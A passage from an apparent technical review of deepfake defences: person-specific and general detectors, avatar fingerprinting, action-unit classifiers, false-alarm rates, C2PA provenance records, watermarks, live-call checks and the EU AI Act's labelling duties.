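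The way Boháček and Farid divided their clips probably also inflated the detector's results. They describe clips that overlap by five seconds, which would give about 6,000 clips from 506 minutes of video, but they report 157,752, which means a new clip starts roughly every fifth of a second. Neighbouring clips would then be almost identical, and a random split would put near-copies of the training clips into the test set.

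In 2022, Boháček and Farid expected the combination of face and gesture to stay reliable for at least a few years, because forgers were concentrating on faces and voices. Whole-scene generators now produce hands as well, though not necessarily a particular person's gestures. The journal version, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* (Boháček and Farid, 2022), added habits of speech to the model.

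Boháček and Farid consider the approach impractical beyond a few world leaders because each person needs a separate model and hours of footage. The 2024 report *Securing the Future of GenAI* estimates that models based on action units and head movement need about an hour. Few people outside public life have even that much suitable video.

### Detection without training on each person

Newer detectors are first trained on how people in general differ, and then need only some authentic videos of the person they are to protect. In *MOTIF*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) trained a network on interviews with roughly 5,500 people, using no fakes. Software fits a 3D morphable model to each frame and records 150 numbers: 80 for the shape of the face, 64 for the expression and six for the position and angle of the head. The network turns three seconds of these numbers into a point in an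 abstract space. Training moves the points for clips of the same person, mostly from different videos, closer together and moves the points for different people apart.

To check a new video, MOTIF measures how similar it is to the person's authentic videos and compares the result with how similar those videos are to one another. For example, if the authentic videos score 0.80 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new video that scores 0.65 is three standard deviations below that average. A second network does the same for the movement of 968 points on the lips, and MOTIF averages the two results.

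Affatato and colleagues did not rerun the 2019 detector, but they did test ID-Reveal, a person-specific detector from 2021 that also uses a 3D morphable model. They compared both with LipForensics, a general detector from the same year that learned from examples of fakes. One of their test collections, DeepSpeak, contains output from fairly recent programs, including LivePortrait and MEMO under reenactment and LatentSync under lip-sync. The AUCs on DeepSpeak, before and after heavy compression, were:

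| | Face swap | Reenactment | Lip-sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF, original | 0.994 | 0.880 | 0.873 |
| MOTIF, compressed | 0.988 | 0.765 | 0.715 |
| ID-Reveal, original | 0.939 | 0.722 | 0.644 |
| ID-Reveal, compressed | 0.934 | 0.668 | 0.550 |
| LipForensics, original | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.978 |
| LipForensics, compressed | 0.608 | 0.481 | 0.740 |

Person-specific detection still works very well on face swaps, but it is much weaker when the fake shows the target's own face, and ID-Reveal is close to guessing on compressed lip-sync fakes. LipForensics is better than MOTIF at detecting reenactment and lip-sync fakes in clean video, but compression removes most of its advantage. Averaged over four collections, compression lowered MOTIF's score from 0.908 to 0.862 and LipForensics' from 0.952 to 0.704. Older fakes are not always easy to detect. On lip-sync fakes from Wav2Lip, a program published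 in 2020, MOTIF scored 0.972 in one collection and 0.637 in another.

MOTIF's success may depend less on facial habits than the idea behind the 2019 detector suggests. Affatato and colleagues retrained the whole-face network on different parts of its input. It averaged 0.906 over three collections with all 150 numbers, and 0.904 with only the 80 that describe the shape of the face. When they removed all movement by replacing the changing values with their average over the clip, the 150-number version's score fell only to 0.890.

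A reenactment is supposed to preserve the target's resting face shape, which is not a habit. Affatato and colleagues suspect that fitting each frame separately lets some of the expression leak into the shape numbers. Reenactment programs may also distort the target's face. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LivePortrait's output lost much of its resemblance to the target when somebody else drove the animation.

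Photographs of private individuals are easier to obtain than hours of their speeches. *Guard Me If You Know Me* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents VIPGuard, which uses 20 to 40 authentic images of a person to adapt an AI model that handles pictures and text to that individual. The system checks for discrepancies in details such as eye shape or facial outline. It does not analyse movement, though, and its benchmark contains face swaps and wholly synthetic faces but no reenactments or lip-sync fakes.

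All of these detectors need to know whom the video is supposed to show. Arup could in principle have registered its executives, whose videos were already public, and checked the people on the conference call against those records. The victims of the Hong Kong romance frauds could not have done this, because they had no authentic video of the person they thought they were talking to.

### Who is driving the avatar?

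Some synthetic faces are used with everyone's consent. A video-calling program can save bandwidth by sending one picture of the speaker, followed by a compact description of the speaker's movements, from which the receiving computer draws the face. The other caller needs to know whether the person pictured is controlling the face, and a detector that correctly labels it synthetic doesn't show this.

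Prashnani, Nagano and colleagues, in *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos*, call this task avatar fingerprinting. They cite an experiment in which psychologists transferred actors' facial movements to an average head, and viewers could still tell the actors apart. To train software to do the same, the team at NVIDIA recorded 46 people talking in pairs on video calls and added 115 people from two collections of acted speech. Three generators then animated each person's face with their own movements and with everyone else's, producing more than 650,000 synthetic videos.

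The software finds 126 landmarks in each frame and measures the distance between every pair, which gives 7,875 distances. It scales them to reduce the effect of the face's size and shape. A network turns 71 frames of distances into a point, and training adjusts the network to increase

p = N / (N + Q + R)

N measures how close a clip lies to others with the same driver, whatever face they show. Q measures how close it lies to clips that show the same face with a different driver. R measures how close it lies to clips with the same driver but shuffled frames, so that the network has to learn how a smile develops and can't rely on how it typically looks.

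Closeness is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two points. With one clip of each kind, at invented distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 1, the closeness values are 0.78, 0.11 and 0.37, and p is 0.62. If training moves the shuffled clip from a distance of 1 to 2, its closeness drops to 0.02 and p rises to 0.86.

Prashnani and colleagues tested the network on 35 people who were not in its training data. The task was to distinguish videos in which people drove their own faces from videos in which someone else did. The AUC was 0.87, 0.85 and 0.84 for the three generators, and averaged 0.83 for generators absent from training. The 2019 world-leaders method scored 0.73, 0.68 and 0.67, even with a separate model for each person. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which Agarwal and colleagues had designed to separate real video from fake, using hours of footage.

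Prashnani and colleagues found that action units were too coarse for this task, as were the coefficients of a 3D morphable model, which smooth over subtle movements. In their published comparison, which used the coefficients rather than action units, switching to landmark distances raised the AUC from 0.718 to 0.754. The new training method raised it further to 0.868, so the choice of measurements accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

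*Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) does not use landmarks. Its network converts each frame into a set of learned values and subtracts the previous frame's values. If the target's appearance contributes 10 to a value and the driver's movement contributes 1 in one frame and 3 in the next, the totals are 11 and 13, and subtraction leaves 2, which comes from movement alone. The AUC on the NVIDIA videos was 0.877 with the subtraction and 0.649 without it. Movement matters much more here than it does for MOTIF because the authorised and unauthorised videos show the same face.

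An AUC of 0.877 means the software ranks about one pair in eight in the wrong order. Using clips of 128 frames, twice the usual length, raised the AUC to 0.891. Performance may be worse outside this collection. Chapariniya and colleagues tested only generators that predate diffusion models, and they cite work by Sahadewa and colleagues showing that fingerprinting models can learn to recognise the collection a video came from instead of the driver.

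People who show little expression are harder to verify, and a generator that fails to reproduce a telling movement removes the evidence. A more serious problem for all behavioural detectors is that some generators learn the target's own style of movement. Prashnani and colleagues mention such systems but consider them difficult to scale, since each needs training on a particular person. This matters less to a forger targeting one president, whose speeches provide the same hours of footage that the detector needs. Chapariniya and colleagues did not test their method against anyone deliberately trying to defeat it.

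Researchers have extended the question of who is driving to cloned voices, in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026).

A movement signature that can authorise a speaker can also identify someone who wants to stay anonymous. Chapariniya and colleagues cite two studies, *ExpressionAuth* and *FacialMotionID*, in which people were recognised from an avatar's blend-shape weights or from abstract facial motion, without a picture of the face. A user who appears as a cartoon fox may therefore be recognisable from the weights the app transmits. Chapariniya and colleagues call for careful governance of stored signatures, which a company could otherwise use to track a person across avatars.

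## Detecting fakes of anyone from action-unit movement

Researchers have also looked for ways in which fake faces in general move differently from real ones, so that detection doesn't require footage of each person. Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026), in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, tested this with classifiers that received only OpenFace's measurements of action-unit movement. They wanted a method whose results an investigator could explain, which is hard with a large neural network.

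### From 17 action units to eight measures

The videos came from Google's DeepFakeDetection collection, in which actors play scenes such as an angry conversation on a couch or a cheerful speech at a podium. Murphy and colleagues paired each real video with one fake, a face swap made with the original encoder-decoder method. After discarding videos that were too short or that OpenFace tracked badly, they had 232 pairs. They cut each video to ten seconds and used 370 videos for training and 94 for testing.

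OpenFace gave them the intensity of 17 action units in each of 241 frames. They smoothed the values over four frames and rescaled every video to the same average and spread, which removed differences in how strongly people moved but kept the rhythm. Then they looked for units that tend to move together, using a method called non-negative matrix factorisation:

intensity of unit i in frame t ≈ Σ wᵢₖhₖₜ

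Here wᵢₖ is how much unit i belongs to pattern k, and hₖₜ is how active that pattern is in frame t. No value can be negative, so patterns can add up but can't cancel. Murphy and colleagues settled on three patterns. The first resembles a smile and combines AU12 with raised cheeks. The second pushes up the chin, tightens the lips and pulls their corners down. The third raises the brows and upper eyelids.

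The three patterns captured only 42% of the variation, and almost none of the variation in blinks or AU4, which lowers the brows. Classifiers trained on the patterns performed poorly. Murphy and colleagues therefore took the strongest unit in each pattern (AU12; AU17, which raises the chin; and AU1) and calculated 37 measures of how it changed over time. A selection program kept eight of the 111 measures, five of them for AU12.

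Six of the eight describe how well the speed or acceleration of a movement at one moment predicts its value a little later. The simplest is the autocorrelation of speed:

r = Σ(vₜ − v̄)(vₜ₊₁ − v̄) / Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

where vₜ is the change in intensity from one frame to the next and v̄ is the average change. In this example with invented values, two smiles grow from 0 to 3 over seven frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
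|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth smile | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Jerky smile | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The smooth smile changes by 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the jerky one by 1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5. Both have an average change of 0.5, but r is 0.25 for the smooth smile and −0.5 for the jerky one. Murphy and colleagues found that irregularities in speed and acceleration were more pronounced in the fakes.

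### Right about two videos in three

The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 66.0% of the test videos correctly, with an AUC of 0.694. With only 94 videos, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.585 to 0.804. Logistic regression, which adds up the weighted measures, classified 56.4% correctly, too close to guessing to count as a success. The classifier therefore has to consider combinations of measures, because fakes don't just score higher or lower on each one.

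Murphy and colleagues kept each real video and its fake on the same side of the train-test split. They don't mention keeping each actor's videos together, so some people may appear in both the training and test videos, which would make the task easier.

The random forest did better on videos in which the actors showed an emotion. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| | Emotional videos (58) | Other videos (36) |
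|---|---|---|
| All videos classified correctly | 72.4% | 55.6% |
| Fakes classified correctly | 65.5% (19 of 29) | 83.3% (15 of 18) |
| Real videos classified correctly | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 27.8% (5 of 18) |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a test of this size had only a 38.5% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they saw, and that they would have needed about 130 videos in each group. Still, the classifier labelled nearly all the unemotional videos fake, including 13 of the 18 real ones. Training it on equal numbers of emotional and unemotional videos didn't help with those real videos.

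Murphy and colleagues suggest that face swapping damages emotional movement in particular, but their results give this only weak support. They trained another classifier on real videos to tell positive, neutral and negative expressions apart. It was right for 59.6% of the real test videos and 51.1% of the fakes, a difference of four videos out of 47. Its accuracy on negative expressions fell from 50% to 25%, but only 12 real and 12 fake videos showed such expressions, and the drop disappeared when they repeated the analysis with all the training data.

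Much larger detectors are also more likely to judge a face fake when it doesn't move much. Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026), in *When Stillness Looks Fake*, ran 16 published detectors on real conversations and compared clips of the same person talking and listening. In one collection, all 16 tended to give the listening clips higher fake scores. With thresholds adjusted to that collection, the typical detector flagged 7.4% of the listening clips as fake and 2.8% of the talking ones.

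All 16 were trained on the real videos in *FaceForensics++*, where people nearly always talk. Only about ten of its 2,142 real training clips had as little mouth movement as a typical listener. Murphy and colleagues' classifier may have a different weakness, since its unemotional videos also contain speech. But a newsreader with a neutral face or someone listening on a video call could trigger false alarms from either type of detector.

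### What people see in moving dots

Murphy and colleagues also asked 89 people to judge 40 of the videos, half of them fake. The participants saw only dots that followed points on the face, so they had to rely on movement, as the classifier did. They were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The random forest reached 55.0% on the same videos, most of which were unemotional.

The participants' majority verdict matched the classifier's on 13 of the 16 emotional videos, but on just 13 of the other 24, about what chance would produce. Participants' accuracy didn't vary with the two measures that mattered most to the classifier, so the agreement doesn't show that they noticed the same irregularities it did. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people and software may complement each other, though these participants' accuracy gives little reason to expect much from combining the two.

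The study covers one older face-swap program and one collection of acted scenes. To get reliable action units, Murphy and colleagues also removed 62 pairs that OpenFace tracked poorly, including every scene of an angry actor walking down a hall towards the camera. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists extreme head poses, covered faces, uneven light, blur and low resolution among the conditions that make automatic readings of expression less reliable. All of these are common in videos that people share online.

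### Using action units to guide a video network

Action units can also help a neural network that processes the whole picture. *Detecting Localized Deepfake Manipulations Using Action Unit-Guided Video Representations* (Anand, Sankar and Nair, 2025) describes a detector of this kind for small edits, such as a raised eyebrow or a smile turned into a look of disgust.

The detector takes 16 frames from a video and cuts them into 1,568 blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep. Two encoders process the blocks. Anand and colleagues first trained both on 35,000 videos of celebrities' faces. They hid half the blocks and trained one encoder to help reconstruct the missing parts of the picture, and the other to help produce 16 maps per frame, each marking where on the face one action unit acts.

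To join the encoders, Anand and colleagues used cross-attention, a calculation that decides how much each block should draw on every other block. For a block i, the result is

new value of block i = Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ comes from the picture encoder and the shares aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The shares depend on how well a query from the action-unit encoder matches a key from the picture encoder. If a block at the eyebrow gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3 to two others with values of 10 and 20, its new value is 13. In this way the action-unit encoder directs attention, while the picture encoder supplies what the network sees there.

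Anand and colleagues then trained the combined network on 700 real and 3,600 fake videos from *FaceForensics++*, none of which contained the small edits it was meant to detect. They tested it on 50 videos made with each of seven editing programs. The network's AUC was between 0.872 and 0.931, compared with 0.652 to 0.755 for SBI, the best of nine other detectors. On four older collections, mostly of face swaps and reenactments, the network scored 0.910 to 0.972, about as well as the other detectors.

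They also tested each encoder on its own:

| | Lowest AUC on the seven programs | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neither encoder prepared in advance | 0.321 | 0.397 |
| Picture encoder only | 0.526 | 0.653 |
| Action-unit encoder only | 0.751 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.872 | 0.935 |

Adding the action-unit encoder raised the AUC by 0.28 to 0.35, far more than action units contributed to the realism of image generators in the tests by Lyu and colleagues. But the combined network is also larger than either half. A fairer comparison would have replaced the action-unit encoder with another encoder of the same size, trained on something else.

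This detector may also make little use of facial movement. According to the appendix, Anand and colleagues made the training maps by fitting ellipses to landmarks on the face. These maps show where the brows are, but not necessarily whether they are raised. The 16 frames are evenly spaced, so in a ten-second clip they would be more than half a second apart, too far to show a jerky smile. Some of the edits, such as changing the nose or apparent age, involve no action units. The network may have learned to inspect each part of the face closely, which would be useful but would not show how faces move.

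Some of the other detectors' scores are strange. One got 0.271 on one editing program, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, so it usually rated the edited videos as more real than the authentic ones. In a second benchmark, *RLDF* (2026), small edits were also harder to detect, but the drop was smaller. In one of its tests, SBI's AUC was 0.96 for fakes of the full face, 0.79 when only the mouth was fake and 0.77 when only the eyes were. The UCF detector's AUCs were 0.99, 0.95 and 0.87.

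Anand and colleagues' network lost confidence when the subject faced sideways or something covered part of the face.

### What each kind of fake should do to movement

Murphy and colleagues tested only face swaps. For other kinds of fakes, we have to reason from how they are made, and experiments have checked only parts of that reasoning.

In a face swap, small movements could get lost when the encoder compresses the actor's expression, and small errors could differ from frame to frame and make the face jerky. Murphy and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although they didn't trace the irregularities to any step in the process. Cascone and colleagues measured how quickly the opening between the lips changed in *FaceForensics++*. By their figures, the typical rate was about 33% lower in encoder-decoder swaps than in real clips, but only 2% lower in swaps by an older graphics program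 that leaves the original mouth in place. Murphy and colleagues would probably have missed a loss like this, because they rescaled every video to the same spread.

A reenactment should largely copy the driver's natural timing, which would leave a general detector little to find. But the copy is imperfect. By Cascone and colleagues' figures, there is about 23% less mouth movement in Face2Face videos than in real ones. Some reenactments can also be detected easily. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) describes a detector that compares lip movement with head pose and was almost perfect on four video-driven generators, including X2Face. However, it was trained on those generators, so it may have learned their particular faults.

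Lip-sync fakes leave the brows unaltered, so Murphy and colleagues' measures of inner-brow movement (AU1) should be useless for detecting them. Their measures of the lip corners (AU12) and chin (AU17) might still work, but none of these studies tested them on lip-sync fakes. The best evidence on such fakes comes from *LADDER* (Chen and Xu, 2026), which tracks the vertical movement of 64 points around the lips and uses neither action units nor pixels.

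They first found that the amount of movement is a poor clue, because lips in fakes by the program Wav2Lip moved 39% more than real speakers' lips, while those in fakes by another program, IP-LAP, moved 31% less. A better clue is the ratio of a movement's jerk (how quickly its acceleration changes) to its size. This ratio was 3% to 38% higher than in real speech for all five programs they tested. IP-LAP's lips, for example, moved 31% less than real ones but had only about 5% less jerk.

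On fakes from three lip-sync programs absent from its training, LADDER's AUC was 0.878 with light compression and 0.624 with heavy compression. A pixel-based detector did better at both levels, though LADDER was less affected by blur and poor light. Chen and Xu also tested fakes, mostly face swaps, whose mouth movement came from a real speaker. The jerk ratio's AUC on these was 0.552, close to guessing, which supports the idea that movement copied from a person looks natural. This result is hard to reconcile with Murphy and colleagues' unless the two face-swap methods or the two sets of measures differ enough to explain it.

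Full generation invents the movement of the whole face. A model trained on enough video might reproduce the average rhythm of facial movement but still make everyone smile alike, or it might leave no measurable trace. None of these studies tested action-unit detectors on fully generated video, but other detectors have been tested on it. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips and 2,420 generated clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They tested nine detectors trained on *FaceForensics++*. The best had an AUC of 0.697, and several were close to 0.5. The AUC of DFD-FCG, one of the detectors with a bias against still mouths, fell from 0.943 on an earlier collection to 0.498 on this one.

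People did little better. In silent five-second clips, volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos.

Newer training data sometimes improved detection and sometimes worsened it. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one generator at a time and tested it on different kinds of scene. Its average AUC rose from 0.760 to 0.823 with one generator's clips but fell to 0.723 with another's. The improved version also scored at least 0.931 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data.

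Analyzing emotion may slightly improve a detector of this sort. *EMO-BOOST* (Marik, Klemt and Rohrbach, 2026) combined a standard audio-visual detector with a second network that checks whether facial emotion is consistent over time and matches the voice. This raised the average AUC by 2.1% on kinds of manipulation left out of training. The second network uses learned representations of emotion, so the gain is not evidence for action units, though it fits Murphy and colleagues' suspicion that emotion is poorly reproduced in forgeries.

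### False alarms when fakes are rare

Half of Murphy and colleagues' test videos were fake. On a website or a company's video calls, the share would be far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. The chance that a flagged video really is fake is

P = s × b / [s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of videos that are fake, s is the sensitivity (the share of fakes the detector catches) and c is the specificity (the share of real videos it passes). The random forest had a sensitivity of 72.3% and a specificity of 59.6%.

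If one video in 1,000 were fake, a hypothetical rate, 100,000 videos would include 100 fakes, and the detector would flag about 72 of them. It would also flag 40.4% of the 99,900 real videos, or about 40,360, which is roughly 560 false alarms for every fake it finds. A flagged video would have a 0.18% chance of being fake, compared with 0.1% before the test.

For at least half the alarms to be correct at this sensitivity, the detector could flag no more than about one in 1,380 real videos. Alarms are more reliable when an investigator already has good reason to suspect the videos being checked. If half of those videos are fake, as in the test, 64% of alarms are correct.

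Stricter settings would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes, and a threshold chosen on one collection may not give the same false-alarm rate on another. Chen and Xu set LADDER's threshold to flag 1% of real videos in its training collections. The same threshold flagged 15% to 26% of real videos in one new collection and 35% to 78% in another, depending on the language. Adjusting the threshold with 20 real videos from the new source brought the rate down to 3.5% or less. With one fake in 1,000 videos, a 3.5% rate would still make 97% of alarms false, even if the detector caught every fake.

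## Provenance: Content Credentials, watermarks and labelling duties

In provenance systems, cameras, editing programs and AI generators attach information about a file's origin when they make it, whereas a detector looks for signs of forgery in a suspicious video. The best-known system is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA warns in its explainer for the current version, 2.4, that provenance alone can't show whether a video is true.

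### What a Content Credential contains

A Content Credential is a signed record about an image, video, sound recording or document. The program that creates the credential adds statements about the file, called assertions, such as when a camera recorded it, what edits a program made and whether AI was used. C2PA's guidance for developers includes a tag, trainedAlgorithmicMedia, for files that come from a generative model.

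To tie the record to one particular file, the software calculates a cryptographic hash, a number that depends on every part of the content. A toy version for a picture of four pixels multiplies each pixel's brightness by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 97. If the brightness values are 12, 40, 7 and 99, the hash is

(12 × 1 + 40 × 2 + 7 × 3 + 99 × 4) mod 97 = 509 mod 97 = 24

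Brightening the third pixel from 7 to 8 changes the sum to 512 and the hash to 27. This toy hash offers no security, because anybody could find other pixel values that also give 24. C2PA uses standard functions such as SHA2-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and considers a match with any other file practically impossible.

The software also hashes the assertions, combines those hashes and signs the result with a private key, a secret number held by the device or program. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner. If someone changes an assertion, its hash changes and the signature check fails.

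A forger can create a key and a certificate too, so the viewer's software checks whether the certificate traces back to an accepted issuer on a trust list. C2PA (2025) keeps a second list for time-stamp authorities, which confirm that a signature existed by a given time.

With a suitable app, a viewer can therefore check that neither the video nor its record has changed since signing, and that the signer is on the list. The app can't check whether the signer filled in the record honestly, or whether the scene in front of the camera was what it seemed. Independent security researchers who analysed the standard's protocols concluded that the current specifications don't achieve their claimed security goals.

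### One clip from phone to platform

Suppose a company wants an animated double of its chief executive to congratulate the staff. A performer records the speech on a phone, and software converts the performance into blend-shape weights. A renderer draws the executive's digital head, and an editor adds the sound and posts the clip on a social platform. Each step gives the company a chance to add to the record, and a chance to lose it:

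| Step | What the record could contain | How it could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phone films the driver | device, time, hash of the recording | the app doesn't support the standard, or keeps only the weights |
| Software measures the weights | the driver's recording and the program used | the weights go to the next program as bare numbers |
| Renderer draws the head | the digital head and the animation | the renderer writes new frames without a record |
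| Editor assembles the clip | the cuts, the soundtrack, the rendered video | an older program saves the clip without the record |
| Platform publishes it | the upload and the platform's own changes | the platform compresses the clip again or strips the record |

The phone's record is genuine, but it shows only that a camera filmed the performer. The renderer draws the executive's face afterwards. A viewer who saw the words "recorded on a phone" without the later steps would be badly misled.

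C2PA calls the files used to make a new file its ingredients. Each ingredient can bring its own provenance record, so the records form a family tree. The finished clip normally contains only the ingredients' records, not the ingredients themselves, so viewers can't recalculate the hash of, for example, the recording that drove the facial animation. They have to rely on the editing program, which checks each ingredient when the user adds it and stores the result.

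The tree can also have gaps. C2PA gives the example of somebody who crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, then opens it in one that does. The new record doesn't list the crop, but its signer implicitly vouches for the crop. A face replacement, which is a much more serious change, could go unrecorded in the same way. The second program can detect that the hash no longer matches if the old record is still attached, but it has nothing to compare if that record is gone.

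Ordinary compression also changes the hash, so even an honest platform breaks the link unless it signs a new record for its own version. C2PA therefore adds "soft bindings", which help software find a lost record in online storage. A soft binding can be an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, a number calculated from the picture that, unlike a cryptographic hash, stays similar when the picture changes slightly. A record found this way describes the original file. The viewer can compare the copy with the original, but the record doesn't guarantee that compression is the only difference.

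### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so removing the attached record doesn't remove it. A simple kind adds a faint pattern that looks random. The program gives every pixel a secret value pᵢ of +1 or −1, then makes the pixel slightly brighter or darker accordingly. The detector, which knows the pattern, calculates

score = (1/n) × Σ pᵢyᵢ

where n is the number of pixels and yᵢ is how far pixel i lies above or below the picture's average brightness. The picture's own light and dark areas have nothing to do with the pattern, so in the sum they nearly cancel. The watermark always agrees with the pattern and adds up.

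Suppose the watermark changes each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, too little to see, and the picture's brightness typically varies by 50 levels. Over a million pixels, chance variation in the detector's score is about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. A watermarked picture scores about 1, or 20 times that. If compression weakens the pattern to a quarter of its strength, the score falls to 0.25, still five times the chance variation. But then cropping the picture to 10,000 pixels increases the chance variation to 0.5, which hides the watermark. The detector also has to work out which part of the pattern the crop contains.

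Google's SynthID uses neural networks, rather than a fixed pattern, to add and read its watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the version for still pictures. A positive result means that a generator equipped with SynthID probably made or altered the picture. It doesn't identify the person who used the generator or show whether the picture is misleading. A negative result can mean that the picture is a real photograph, that it is a fake from a generator without SynthID, or that the watermark is too damaged to read.

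Evidence that a watermark survives editing should include both the share of marked pictures the detector still recognises after a particular edit and the share of unmarked pictures it flags by mistake. Both are needed because a detector can always recognise more of the damaged watermarks by accepting lower scores, but it then raises more false alarms. Clips on social platforms are usually resized, cropped and repeatedly compressed, so tests for that setting should combine these edits, which can do more damage together than any one alone.

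Whether a clip has a watermark also depends on how it was made. A commercial generator can mark everything it produces, because every picture passes through the company's software. A digital head drawn by a conventional renderer never passes through a generator, so the clip has no watermark unless the makers of the rendering or editing software add one.

### What a missing record means

C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. The credentials are optional, and many ordinary events can remove them. Their absence would be informative only if nearly all real videos had them.

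If a collection of 10,000 videos contains 100 fakes, none with a provenance record, and 10% of the real videos have one, then 8,910 real videos lack a record. A video without a record would have a 100/9,010, or 1.1%, chance of being fake, compared with 1% for the whole collection. If 95% of the real videos had records, only 495 would lack one, and the chance would rise to 100/595, or 17%, so about five in six videos without records would still be real.

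Adoption has to be high at every step for most real videos to reach viewers with their provenance record. In a hypothetical case where 40% of cameras attached a record, half of all editing kept it and half of all uploads preserved it, only 10% of real videos would reach viewers with their record. C2PA reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. This shows wide interest among companies, but the figure would count an organisation that signs one picture a year the same as one that signs every video on its service. It doesn't measure how many cameras sign by default, or how many videos still have a record after someone has shared them.

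### Recording the driver, the consent and the rig

A viewer of an animated face might want to know who performed the movements, whether the person shown agreed, and which digital head the animators used, as well as which programs made the video. The details about consent and the digital head distinguish an authorised double from an impersonation, though they matter little for a holiday photograph.

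C2PA's core specification leaves out people's identities, partly to protect privacy, but it lets others add their own types of assertion. The Creator Assertions Working Group produced one such extension, *Identity Assertion*. A named person or organisation signs a list of hashes that point to other statements in the record, and can also state their role in making the file. Their signature is separate from that of the camera or editing program. A performer could use it to confirm that their performance drove the chief executive's double.

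The table below proposes a further step using the standard's existing parts. The consent and rig entries are suggestions and do not describe a product.

| Entry | Who would sign | What a viewer could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | the performer | that this person claims the performance | whether the movement in the clip really came from it |
| Consent | the target | which use the target approved, and until when | whether the target has since withdrawn consent |
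| Rig | the studio or software company that supplied it | which digital head the renderer used | what material its makers used to build it |

The target has to sign the consent entry personally, or through an agent the viewer can verify, because a user's own statement that the target agreed would add little to the promise Epic Games already requires for MetaHuman. The entry should also cover a specific use. For example, an executive who approves a greeting to staff has not approved an announcement to investors. A signature over the hash of the finished clip would show which clip the executive approved.

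For the rig entry, the supplier would need to give each rig an identifier that stays the same between versions, because a hash of the digital head would change whenever an artist adjusted a wrinkle. Publishing the blend-shape weights would let viewers compare the performance with the finished face, but it could also identify the driver, since researchers have recognised people from such weights alone. The record could instead store a hash of the weights, which would let an investigator with the original file check it without making the driver's movements public.

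Software that identifies a driver from their movements could help check the first entry, but it makes too many errors to settle a dispute.

None of these entries would stop a forger, who can leave them out, but they would help honest productions prove that a double was authorised. They could do more if a platform required the target's signature for any realistic double of certain people, such as election candidates, because a missing entry would then have consequences. The platform would still need detectors to recognise the candidate's face and tell an animated double from ordinary footage. The rig entry would have the narrowest use, because many forgers don't need a rig.

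### Checks during a live call

A video call has no finished file to hash. Live broadcasts pose a similar problem, which version 2.3 of the C2PA specification addresses by dividing the stream into short segments (C2PA, 2026). In one method, every segment carries its own full record. In the other, the first segment carries the record and a set of temporary keys, and each later segment needs only a small signature made with one of those keys. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance (SVTA), an industry body, says it offers developers free software that checks both kinds. A viewer's player can then detect whether somebody has altered a segment in transit.

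Broadcasting and streaming are the intended uses. In a two-way call, signatures would help only if signing began at the camera. If another program changed the caller's face before the calling app signed the video, the fake would carry a valid signature.

Participants can protect themselves more simply by checking the request through a second channel that they choose themselves. In the Arup fraud, the fraudsters moved the victim from the video meeting to instant messaging, which they also controlled. A call to the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own directory would probably have reached the real one. This check doesn't depend on the picture, so it works as well against a perfect fake as a poor one. People under pressure skip it, however, so a company needs a rule that large payments always wait for this call. The check also doesn't help victims of romance frauds, who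 had no independent way to reach the person on the screen.

A challenge test is a request to do something that may not be possible with a deepfake, such as answer an unexpected question. Such a question would have exposed the prerecorded Arup video, but not the romance scammers in Hong Kong, who changed their faces live.

A physical challenge, such as turning to the side or passing a hand in front of the face, tests the software instead. It may work, since Deep Video Portraits and LivePortrait both have trouble with large differences in head angle, and the fake job applicants described by the FBI could be heard coughing without appearing to cough. But these are faults in particular programs, some of them old, and they don't show how often a challenge would expose a fake during a call. A generator that produces the whole scene can also draw the hand. Visible errors are a good reason to stop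 the call, but their absence should not be enough to release a payment.

### The European Union's marking and labelling duties

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes two duties on makers of synthetic video. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply a generator, to mark its output in a form that software can read and to make sure people can detect the mark. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people or organisations that use a generator professionally, to tell viewers openly when they publish a deepfake. The hidden mark doesn't satisfy the second duty, because viewers must be able to learn what they are watching without a special tool.

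Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The amendment did not delay the duty to label deepfakes. The law firm Cooley dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

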